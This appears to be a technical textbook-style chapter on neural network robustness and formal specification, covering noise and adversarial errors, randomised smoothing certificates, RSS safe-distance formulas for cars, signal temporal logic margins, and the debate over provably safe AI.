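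The result extends to neural networks if the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to the input. Fawzi and colleagues tested this with three network designs on handwritten digits, small photographs and large photographs. For values of m from d/4 down to d/100, the average length of the required change was within about 10 percent of the prediction. They also drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries, and the boundaries looked flat except where several labels met. The slices support the assumption of flatness but do not prove it, since each shows only two of many thousands of directions.

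The table gives √d for some of the systems discussed so far.

| System | Number of inputs d | √d |
|---|---|---|
| Braking car with one distance sensor | 1 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu network | 5 | 2.2 |
| Parking network (lidar readings only) | 305 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10 colour picture | 3,072 | 55 |
| Colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 |

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) showed in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that the gap also depends on how the classifier uses its inputs. For a linear classifier with weights w and errors spread evenly over a box, the gap is about ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, again up to a constant. This ratio is √d if all the weights have the same size, but 1 if the classifier uses only one input. A network that based its decision on a single pixel would therefore have almost no gap, however large the picture.

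Correlated noise changes the gap too. For Gaussian noise whose variances add up to 1, Franceschi and colleagues found that the gap is about ‖w‖₂ divided by the standard deviation that the noise produces in the score. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every input, the gap is again √d. If all the noise lies in the direction of w, as with the temperature drift, the gap disappears.

### What errors in noise reveal about attacks

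Because of this gap, good performance in noise is weak evidence of resistance to attack. Errors in noise, however, are strong evidence of vulnerability. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a formula for linear classifiers:

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here μ is the error rate under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If the error rate is 1 percent at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original input. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a very small change even when the error rate under noise seems low.

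To see whether neural networks behave similarly, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network mislabeled 1 percent of the noisy copies of each test image. They then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The largest departure was in a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns to correctly label images altered by an attack. Its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

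For any classifier whose error rate μ on noisy images is below one half, a theorem also shows that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A classifier with a flat boundary reaches this limit exactly. At σ = 0.1, keeping the typical noisy copy at least 1.0 away from an error would require an error rate below Φ(−10), or about 8 in 10²⁴, which is too low for any test to confirm by counting failures.

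The theorem concerns attacks on images that are already noisy. For clean images, the evidence linking noise tolerance to attack resistance is experimental, and the link has exceptions. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network but handled noise no better.

Noise tests can still expose defences that do not work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken with stronger attacks, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test also takes much less computation than a proof of robustness, so it is a sensible first check.

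Training against one kind of disturbance often helps with the other. Training with Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to attack, and adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures. Kindermans and Staats (2022) saw a larger effect in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary between the labels. Training with Gaussian noise removed roughly 90 percent of the adversarial errors, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, where people also found the pictures hard.

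The benefit does not extend to every disturbance. In Ford and colleagues' tests, both kinds of training made networks worse at handling fog and changes in contrast. On the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network was 55 percent accurate, compared with 85 percent for an ordinary one. Even tolerance to Gaussian noise can be narrow. One network trained with such noise correctly labelled 57 percent of heavily noisy photographs, but only 10 percent after JPEG compression, a change people could hardly see.

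### Four definitions of robustness

Part of the confusion between noise and attack comes from the word "robustness", which has several formal meanings. Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues (2021), in *Property-driven Training*, compare four definitions that underlie different training methods. Let x̂ be an image with correct label c, and let f(x) contain the probability that the network gives to each label. Each definition sets a condition for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε:

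- *Classification robustness:* c has the highest probability in f(x).
- *Strong classification robustness:* f_c(x) ≥ η, so the correct label has at least a fixed probability η.
- *Standard robustness:* ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ Δ, so the output changes by at most a fixed amount Δ.
- *Lipschitz robustness:* ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖, so the output changes by at most L times the change in the input.

Casadio and colleagues first write the standard and Lipschitz conditions using the correct output, then recommend replacing it with the network's own output, f(x̂), so that the conditions penalise a network only for being unstable and not also for being wrong. Classification robustness also penalises wrong outputs, since a network that mislabels x̂ cannot satisfy it. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) distinguishes classification robustness from a weaker version, in which the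 network may give any label, provided it gives the same one throughout the ball. The weaker version corresponds to local robustness.

*Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness.* Within the ball, ‖x − x̂‖ is at most ε, so the output changes by at most Lε, and standard robustness holds with Δ = Lε. The converse fails for every L. The function f(x) = min(Δ, 2L|x|) never differs from f(0) by more than Δ, but close to zero it changes by 2L times the change in the input.

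*Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5.* The probabilities add up to 1, so if the correct label has more than half, every other label has less. With η = 0.4 this proof fails, because the correct label could have 0.4 and another label 0.45. The converse is false. A network that gives three labels the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 everywhere in the ball always predicts the first, but it does not satisfy the strong definition for η = 0.52, the value Casadio and colleagues use.

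*Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other.* Casadio and colleagues describe a network that gives a picture of a handwritten 7 a 51 percent probability of being a 7. If a small change raises this to 91 percent, classification robustness allows it because the label stays the same, but standard robustness with Δ = 0.1 does not because the output changes by more than 0.1. If a small change instead lowers the probability to 49 percent and the network chooses 9, standard robustness allows it but classification robustness does not.

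Standard robustness does guarantee the correct label if the network is confident enough. Suppose that at x̂ the probability of the correct label exceeds every other by more than 2Δ. If output changes are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, no probability can change by more than Δ, so the correct label remains the most probable. With Lipschitz robustness, a lead of more than 2Lε is enough. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.85 and another label 0.15 has a lead of 0.7, so it keeps the correct label if Δ is below 0.35.

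All four definitions cover every point in the ball, however unlikely, and none includes a probability of noise. They are therefore suited to attacks, or to noise when an engineer knows only its maximum size. Mangal and colleagues' probabilistic robustness instead permits violations on a small share of realistic inputs.

### Proofs, attacks and random samples

When a network does not meet a definition everywhere, engineers may want to know how far it falls short. Casadio and colleagues propose three measures, which can apply to any of these definitions:

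- *Constraint satisfaction* is the share of images for which the condition holds at every point in the ball.
- *Constraint security* is the share of images for which a particular attack finds no violation.
- *Constraint accuracy* is the average share of randomly chosen points in the ball at which the condition holds.

Satisfaction is never higher than security or accuracy, because an image that meets the condition everywhere also withstands every attack and passes every random test. Either security or accuracy can be the higher of the two. For the input with a score of 50 and a ball of radius 0.1, satisfaction of classification robustness is zero, and so is security against an attack that uses the weights, but accuracy is only 2 parts in a billion billion below 100 percent.

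Casadio and colleagues found a similar contrast on pictures of clothing and German traffic signs. Random sampling gave a constraint accuracy of 100 percent for standard robustness and more than 98 percent for strong classification robustness, though they do not say which networks these figures cover. On small networks with 30 neurons and ordinary training, however, they could prove the tested conditions for only 0 to 1.5 percent of 200 test images, using a radius of 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

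On networks trained for Lipschitz robustness, the proof method proved standard robustness for 100 percent of images in one data set and 97 percent in the other, so the low figures were not simply a failure of the method. But Lipschitz robustness itself held for no image on any network, including those trained for it. The training settings may partly explain this. With L = 10 and a radius of 0.1, the Lipschitz condition allowed the output to change by at most 1, and by less near the centre of the ball, while the standard condition allowed a change of 10 everywhere.

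These networks output scores limited to between −100 and 100, not probabilities, so a score of 0.52 for the correct label is not guaranteed to be the highest. The proof that strong classification robustness implies classification robustness therefore does not apply to these networks.

Casadio and colleagues added two altered copies of each image to the training data, and the resulting networks were easier to attack than networks trained without the copies. Ford and colleagues, however, found that training with noise helped networks resist attacks. They drew new Gaussian noise each time the network saw an image, with standard deviations of up to 0.4. The greater amount and variety of noise may explain the different result.

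### Turning noise tolerance into a certificate against attack

Randomised smoothing uses a network's measured tolerance to noise to certify a new classifier against attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g as

g(x) = the label that f most often gives to x + n

where n is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each input. Suppose f gives the most common label with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then g gives the same label for every input within an ℓ2 distance

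R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof works as follows:

1. An attacker who moves x by a distance s also moves the centre of the noise distribution by s.
2. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability p before the move, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move.
3. For this worst classifier, the probability of the label after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).
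4. That probability stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so the label still wins.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a move of 0.3 can reduce the probability from 90 to about 75 percent at worst. A move of 0.64 can reduce it to 50 percent, and the guarantee does not cover larger moves.

The proof does not depend on the structure of f, so the method works for networks of any size. No larger radius can be proved from p alone, and for a linear classifier the radius is exact. In the 10,000-input example, noise with σ = 0.1 leaves the label unchanged with probability Φ(5), so R = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is the length of the attack that changes every input by 0.005.

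Even with smoothing, a network can tolerate noise much larger than the attacks it is certified to resist. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194. A network that gives the same label to 90 percent of such noisy pictures is certified against attacks of length up to 0.64, which is about 300 times shorter than the noise.

Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and measured how often the smoothed classifier was both correct and certified:

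| Noise σ | Standard accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image, so standard accuracy falls. The radii are also small for an attacker who can change the whole image. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel or 8 levels in 1,000 pixels, but only about two thirds of a level in each value if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values. The ℓ∞ certificates in the previous section, which were for smaller images, covered changes of 1 to 8 levels in every value.

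Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every input certifies only ℓ2 balls directly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other noise distributions that certify regions of different shapes, including regions that allow larger changes in some inputs than in others. It also notes several negative results about the method.

As with *GSmooth*, the certificate does not cover the original network. A computer cannot calculate p exactly for a neural network, so it has to estimate p from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate and accepted a 0.1 percent chance that the stated radius was too large. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, this test can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ. In the 10,000-input example with σ = 0.1, the certified radius is then at most 0.38, while the true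 radius is 0.5.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the test hardware. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, which is still too slow for a controller that acts ten times per second. The prediction program also abstains when the leading label is not clearly ahead, which happened for 12 percent of ordinary pictures with 100 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by altering the image until two labels are almost equally common among the noisy copies. The program may then abstain most of the time, even within the certified radius, so engineers have to decide what the vehicle should do when it receives no label.

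## How domain specifications differ from general robustness properties

A domain specification is a requirement written in the quantities of one application. For example, whoever writes the rule "avoid the other vehicle" has to know how fast vehicles can stop and how close is too close. A general robustness property limits how much a network's output may change when its input changes slightly, without reference to the application. Randomised smoothing certifies this kind of property in the same way for a photograph of a dog as for a photograph of a lorry, and the engineer who runs it does not need to know what the labels are for.

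### The two kinds side by side

| | Domain specification | General robustness property |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write it | Someone who knows the application | Anyone with the network and some sample inputs |
| Knowledge needed | Physical quantities, their units and the outcomes to avoid | A norm and a radius |
| Required output | Any output from a stated acceptable set | The same output as before the change, or nearly the same |
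| Inputs covered | A whole region, such as every gap below 30 m | Usually the surroundings of chosen data points |
| Use for another task | Someone has to rewrite it | The formula carries over, but the radius may not |
| Meaning of a violation | The system can do something its designers ruled out | Two similar inputs get different outputs |

A domain specification states which outputs are acceptable, so it can expose a network that is consistently wrong. One ACAS Xu property, for example, requires a strong right turn when an intruder approaches closely from the left. A network that advised a strong left turn throughout that region would give stable advice but violate the property.

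Domain specifications can cover whole regions of the input space because each input has a meaning, so an inequality such as "distance below 30 m" describes a recognisable set of situations. Recognisable sets of pictures cannot be described this way with pixel values, so robustness proofs start from individual pictures. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a box of radius 8/255 contains at most about one part in 10^3694 of all possible pixel combinations. Most of the other combinations are meaningless noise, but they also include every untested real photograph.

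The robustness requirement cannot usefully be extended to all inputs. If any two pictures within a distance ε of each other had to receive the same label, a picture of a cat and a picture of a lorry would also need the same label, because one can be changed into the other through a series of steps smaller than ε. Over the space of all pixel combinations, only a classifier that always gives the same answer meets this requirement.

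The robustness formula applies to any network with numerical inputs, but a sensible radius depends on the task. In a photograph, a radius of 8/255 allows only a faint change in colour. If a controller's distance input is scaled so that 100 m becomes 1, the same radius allows an error of about 3 m, which is enough to make the braking car hit the obstacle.

A violation of robustness may be harmless or even necessary. The braking car's command, for example, has to jump from driving to braking at some reading. The harm from a misclassification depends on the rest of the system. In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) presents two images that a network in an emergency braking system misclassified, and considers one error unimportant and the other a hazard.

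### A taxonomy of specifications

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) gives the most widely used classification. It groups properties by meaning and notes that the groups overlap. The table lists the main groups.

| Group | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | The whole system behaves acceptably in its surroundings | A moving car keeps a minimum distance from obstacles |
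| Input-output relation | If P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds | If the obstacle is near, the command is to brake |
| Input-output robustness | Similar inputs give similar outputs | Faint noise does not change a picture's label |
| Semantic invariance | All inputs in a stated class give the same output | A detector finds a car wherever it is in the picture |
| Monotonicity | If x₁ ranks below x₂, then f(x₁) does not rank above f(x₂) | A higher income never hurts a loan application |
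| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not influence the decision | Two loan applicants who differ only in sex get the same answer |
| Temporal | Outputs follow a stated pattern over time | A warning always comes before an automatic stop |

Other groups concern the distribution of inputs, how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network, and the correctness of the training algorithm itself.

System-level properties and input-output relations are usually domain specifications, while input-output robustness is a general property. Invariance and monotonicity fall in between because each combines a general formula with one fact about the application. For a braking controller, that fact might be that a shorter distance never requires gentler braking. An engineer can state this without knowing the right braking force for any particular distance.

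Seshia and colleagues also classify properties by how many runs of the system someone must examine to find a violation. One run is enough for a trace property such as "the car never crashes", which a single crash disproves. A hyperproperty concerns several runs together. Monotonicity in loan decisions is an example, because finding a violation requires comparing two decisions.

Robustness around one fixed input is a trace property, since the original output is known and a single altered input can refute the property. Robustness for all inputs is a hyperproperty, because it compares pairs of inputs. Seshia and colleagues note that properties of pairs are in theory not much harder to verify than ordinary safety properties, because a verifier can analyse two copies of the network side by side. But Girard-Satabin and colleagues regard robustness over all inputs as intractable in practice for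 perception networks, and observe that researchers have concentrated on robustness around fixed inputs.

### Deriving a safe distance between cars

Road traffic has a well-developed domain specification for avoiding other vehicles. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn the legal duty of care into mathematics. They start from five common-sense rules:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
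2. When changing lanes, leave the other cars enough room.
3. Even with priority, do not force your way through.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The first rule becomes a formula for the gap between two cars in one lane. The follower drives at speed v_r and the leader at v_f. In the worst case, the leader suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B. For a response time ρ, the follower keeps accelerating at rate a, and then it brakes at rate b, the weakest braking that the rule allows. The derivation compares the points where the two cars stop:

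1. During the response time, the follower travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed v_r + aρ.
2. While braking, it travels another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b).
3. The leader travels v_f²/(2B) before it stops.
4. The gap must cover the difference, so

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B))

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The follower may accelerate at 3 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². The leader brakes at 8 m/s². If the follower accelerates, it travels 10.4 m during the response time, reaches 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 m to stop. The leader stops after 25 m, so the safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m.

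Comparing the stopping points is enough if the leader brakes harder than the follower. After the two speeds become equal, the leader is slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore either at the start or at the end.

When the gap falls below d_min, the rule also requires the follower to accelerate at no more than a for the response time, then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the leader never brakes harder than B or drives backwards. Each dangerous period begins from a safe gap and ends, without a collision, in a safe gap or a standstill. This reduces a requirement about the whole future to a check on the present gap, much as the safety certificate does for the braking car.

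When several cars are nearby, the vehicle can calculate a separate acceleration limit for each and obey the strictest. This would not work if the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached from behind, because it might then have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

For two cars heading towards each other, the safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances. With the same speeds and response time, and with both cars braking at 4 m/s², that gap is about 136 m.

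*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof of the same-direction rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the rule's formula can fail when the follower has the better brakes. If the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the follower needs about 2.4 m, because it gains 0.9 m on the leader during the response time and another 1.5 m before their speeds are equal. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the follower brakes more gently than the leader. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula to cover it.

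### The assumptions decide the distance

The derivation is short, but its result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can prove correct. The table changes one assumption at a time in the 43 m example.

| Changed assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The leader brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 35 m |
| The follower brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m |
| The follower does not accelerate during the response time | 35 m |
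| The response time is 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 63 m |
| The leader can stop instantly | 68 m |

A leader can brake even harder than 8 m/s². Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², but that some on public roads probably exceed this limit. A leader braking at 1 g would raise the safe gap to 48 m. A follower that keeps 43 m complies with the specification, but the proof does not guarantee its safety behind such a leader.

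Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap at 25 m/s for many combinations of braking ability. It ranged from 1.4 m, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a leader with poor ones, to 727 m, for a follower on ice behind a leader with excellent grip. A car that always kept 727 m would be useless in ordinary traffic. They also list events that break the assumptions: a leader slides backwards down an icy hill or hits a fallen boulder, a cargo spill makes the road slippery, or another car cuts in too close.

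Their solution is to divide the operating conditions into small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy slope, and to prove safety separately in each. It remains uncertain whether the car has correctly identified its current region. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the formula continuously instead. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, assesses the state of the road, and the formula limits the follower's assumed braking to what the friction allows. For a friction coefficient of 0.3, the 43 m gap grows to about 64 m if the leader can still brake at 8 m/s². The method adds a margin in poor visibility. The guarantee depends on the model, because the calculated gap is too short if the model mistakes ice for dry asphalt.

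Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the choice trades safety against the flow of traffic. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes its values from a United Nations regulation on automated driving: a reaction time of 0.75 s, comfortable braking at 4 m/s², braking of up to 7 m/s² by the vehicle ahead, and a standstill distance of 2 m. Its formula counts the standstill distance twice and gives a fully safe gap of about 40 m at 20 m/s.

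IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), defines the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of such models must consider in a set of traffic scenarios. A companion document from 2024 gives guidance on finding and validating values for these assumptions. IEEE's working group on behavioural safety states that the standard does not cover perception errors and that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Developers therefore still have to justify the values they choose and deal with sensor errors separately.

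### Signal temporal logic and its margin

A safe distance limits the gap at one moment, but many requirements concern a whole journey. Engineers often write these in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Seshia and colleagues use it to specify an emergency braking system:

G (car is moving ⇒ distance > Δ)

The operator G means "at every moment" and Δ is the minimum distance, so the formula requires the distance to exceed Δ whenever the car is moving. Another operator, F, means "at some moment". Either operator can have a time limit, such as "within 2 seconds".

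STL also gives each run of the system a number, called its robustness in the literature and its margin here to avoid confusion. For a condition such as "distance > 5 m", the margin at one moment is the distance minus 5. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. G takes the smallest margin over time, and F takes the largest.

If Δ is 5 m and the car never stops, a run whose smallest distance is 7.2 m has a margin of 2.2 m, and a run whose smallest distance is 4 m has a margin of −1 m. A run satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if its margin is negative.

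The margin can mix units. Suppose "moving" means faster than 0.5 m/s, and a pedestrian passes 2 m in front of a car waiting at a crossing. The distance condition has a margin of −3 m, but the formula holds with a margin of 0.5 m/s because the car is stationary. An engineer has to rescale the quantities before comparing this margin with one of 2.2 m.

The margin is useful because it shows how close a passing run came to failing. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) report that TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway, had poor margins in tests at certain times of day. Retraining it on the same number of images, spread better over the day, removed the failures. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) uses a smoothed version of the margin in training so the controller can learn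 to increase it.

Both the STL margin and a network's perturbation radius are called robustness, but they measure different things. The margin describes one run in the quantities of the specification, while the perturbation radius describes how far an input can change before the output does. The two can differ widely, as the braking car with a threshold of 27 m shows. If one reading is exactly 27 m, the car brakes at once and stops 2 m from the obstacle, so "distance > 0" has a margin of 2 m. But if that reading is 1 cm too long, the car brakes only at 25 m and touches the obstacle.

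*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) connects the two ideas by studying the largest disturbance of a system under which the same controller still meets its specification. In the example above, this is the largest sensor error the car can tolerate, which is almost zero. The paper derives separate measures for different kinds of specification, such as always avoiding a region or eventually reaching one, because the same disturbance may break one requirement but not another.

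Domain specifications transfer well within their own domain. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses one library of driving conditions for all its data sets. The formulas refer to no particular map and state time in seconds, so one specification works on any scene. A large language model drafts the formulas, and an automatic type check reports errors so they can be repaired. This lets more people write specifications, but the type check catches only malformed formulas, so someone who knows traffic still has to judge whether a well-formed formula states the right rule.

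### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

The formulas for cars assume that the system already knows where the other vehicles are. Girard-Satabin and colleagues divide "do not run over pedestrians" into the requirements that the car detects every pedestrian and that it avoids every pedestrian it has detected. The second can be written in terms of distances and speeds, but writing the first would require describing every image that contains a pedestrian, in any weather and from any camera angle.

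*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) argues that stop signs have no formal definition in terms of pixels, since they can appear in many positions, sizes and orientations. If someone could write such a definition, it would itself work as a detector, and nobody would need to train a network. The lack of a specification is therefore the reason for using machine learning.

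A proof of local robustness needs no definition of a pedestrian, because a person has already labelled the original picture and the label also holds for faintly altered copies. But the proof does not cover a pedestrian who does not closely resemble one in the data.

Specifications are also hard to write for language. A company may want its chatbot to admit that it is a machine whenever a user asks, but people can ask in countless ways, and no list of words defines the question. Small changes are also harder to define for text than for images, because adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase may preserve the meaning even if every word changes.

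### Simulators and generative models

One substitute is to specify the scene instead of the image. A simulator g takes a list of settings s, such as the positions of pedestrians and the weather, and produces an image g(s). The settings record where the pedestrians are, so Girard-Satabin and colleagues can state the requirement as

for every s in S, f(g(s)) lies in Y(s)

S is the set of all scenes, and Y(s) is the set of acceptable outputs for scene s. A property defined on these sets has been verified for a small artificial driving task.

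A proof of this kind covers combinations that a tester might not think of. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal accident in which a car's camera did not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. If lorry colour and sky brightness are both settings of the simulator, the proof covers this combination. The proof does not cover anything the simulator cannot draw. A realistic simulator may also have thousands or millions of settings, which is too many for current verifiers.

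Seshia and colleagues use the same idea to define semantic robustness, a more meaningful version of robustness that requires similar scenes, once rendered as images, to lead to similar outputs. Moving a car by half a metre is a small change to the scene, even though it may change thousands of pixels strongly.

Full proofs are so hard that engineers mostly test in simulators instead. Fremont and colleagues describe more than 1,000 simulated tests in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing in front of an automated car. Several dozen of these tests violated the safety specification. They then repeated selected tests on a track with a real car and a robotic dummy, and one ended in a collision. The simulator had predicted the general behaviour well, but the real car's paths differed significantly from the simulated ones.

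A simulator that is accurate for one car may also be wrong for the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine new driving software that, with probability 10⁻⁸, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. A simulator tuned to the old software need not include that reaction. They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software.

A generative model can replace a hand-built simulator. This is a neural network G, trained on real images, that turns a scene description s and a short vector of random numbers z into a new image. The scene description fixes what the image must show, and z accounts for everything else, such as texture and lighting. The property becomes

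for every s in S and every z in Z, f(G(s, z)) lies in Y(s)

Since G is also a network, a verifier can join it to f and analyse the two as one network, as in the competition benchmark that slants handwritten digits.

The entries of z usually follow a Gaussian distribution, which is unbounded, but a verifier works best when Z is a bounded box. If z has 10 independent entries and the box extends two standard deviations either side of the mean, it covers only 63 percent of what G generates. Widening the box to three standard deviations raises this to 97 percent but makes the proof harder. Even a proof for every z would not cover real images that G never produces. G may also generate an image that does not match s, in which case Y(s) is the wrong requirement.

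### Networks and sentence embeddings as specifications

Xie and colleagues use a second network to supply the missing definition. They train a network g to recognise stop signs and then require of the driving network f:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Because this specification relates the outputs of two networks given the same input, an ordinary verifier can check it. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on the verifier Marabou and tested it on traffic signs and handwritten digits. They suggest that regulators or testing bodies could provide reference networks.

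The proof is only as reliable as g. If g misses a sign that is partly covered by snow, f may drive past it without violating the property. If g sees a sign where there is none, the property requires needless braking. Errors that both networks share are the worst case, because the verifier then reports no problem. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data and preferably giving it a different design, which makes shared errors less likely but cannot rule them out.

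Another weakness is that g produces an output for every input, including meaningless noise, so a verifier may return a counterexample that no camera would record. Xie and colleagues propose additional specification networks that recognise realistic inputs. The requirement then applies only to images that such a network accepts, and the network's errors also become part of the specification.

For language, a common substitute is a region of sentence embeddings. An embedding is a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings usually have similar vectors. To specify the question "Are you a machine?", an engineer can proceed as follows:

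1. Collect many ways of asking the question and compute their embeddings.
2. Draw the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
3. Prove that the classifier recognises the question everywhere in the box.

The proof covers infinitely many vectors, but few new sentences may have embeddings among them. Suppose the engineer collects 100 phrasings and the entries of the embedding are independent. A new phrasing then falls within the collected range of any one entry with probability 99/101. It falls within the range of every entry, and so inside the box, 55 percent of the time with 30 entries but only 0.05 percent of the time with 384. Real entries are correlated, so the true figures differ, but a box that fits a hundred examples tightly may still miss almost every new one.

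A larger box contains more phrasings of the question, but also more sentences with other meanings, for which the required answer is wrong. The engineer can use held-out sentences to measure how often the box misses a phrasing and how often it includes a sentence with another meaning, but this statistical test doesn't prove that the box matches the question's meaning.

### The dispute over specifying the real world

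*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to extend formal guarantees to AI systems in general. The approach has three parts: a safety specification, a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier to establish that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Critics mostly doubt that anyone can supply the specification and the world model.

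Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no one can describe the physical world in symbols precisely enough to guarantee what happens in it. Engineers used a formal tool on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, which could rule out certain faults in the program but not a failed landing. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

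Dickson's hardest cases involve the human body. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can never produce anything harmful would require a model of how any sequence might affect a person. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson adds that a buyer would also have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

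Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with a world model and a specification, someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather analyse threats directly.

Steve Omohundro, a proponent of provably safe systems, agreed in a reply to Dickson's essay with most of its specific points but not its conclusion. He expects AI systems and their adversaries to become much more powerful, which makes strong guarantees more necessary, and argues that engineers can design systems that are feasible to verify. This answers the objection for new machines with simple interfaces, but designing a machine for verification does not simplify the people and surroundings it affects.

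David Manheim makes a narrower case in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. A synthesiser does not need a model of the human body if it only has to screen every order and refuse any that is not clearly safe. For cars, Manheim proposes combining a verified operating-system core, sensors with known failure rates, and a simple program that blocks any command from the neural network that would break the RSS rules. The resulting claim is that the car does not cause a crash if the physics, the sensor data and the assumptions about other road users are right.

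Commenters criticized the conditions. One called RSS an extremely simplified toy world and argued that the whole difficulty is carrying its results over to real roads. The same commenter noted that RSS does not prove Manheim's claim that such cars would only "have" accidents if their sensors failed, and Manheim changed "have" to "cause". Another commenter worried that the blocking program might have to be so strict that the car could hardly drive. Manheim replied that, apart from lane changes, following the rules mostly means limiting speed, which a simple program can check.

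The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a perception system can't reliably recognise everything it has never seen before. He suggested calling the goal "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim agreed and added the phrase to the title.

Some assumptions can also be checked while the system operates. Fremont and colleagues describe monitors that detect when a car is leaving the conditions for which its proof holds and switch to a fallback, such as a controlled stop. The world model then doesn't have to be right everywhere, as long as the monitor detects the change in time. Unfamiliar inputs, the problem Dietterich raises, also affect monitors for perception.

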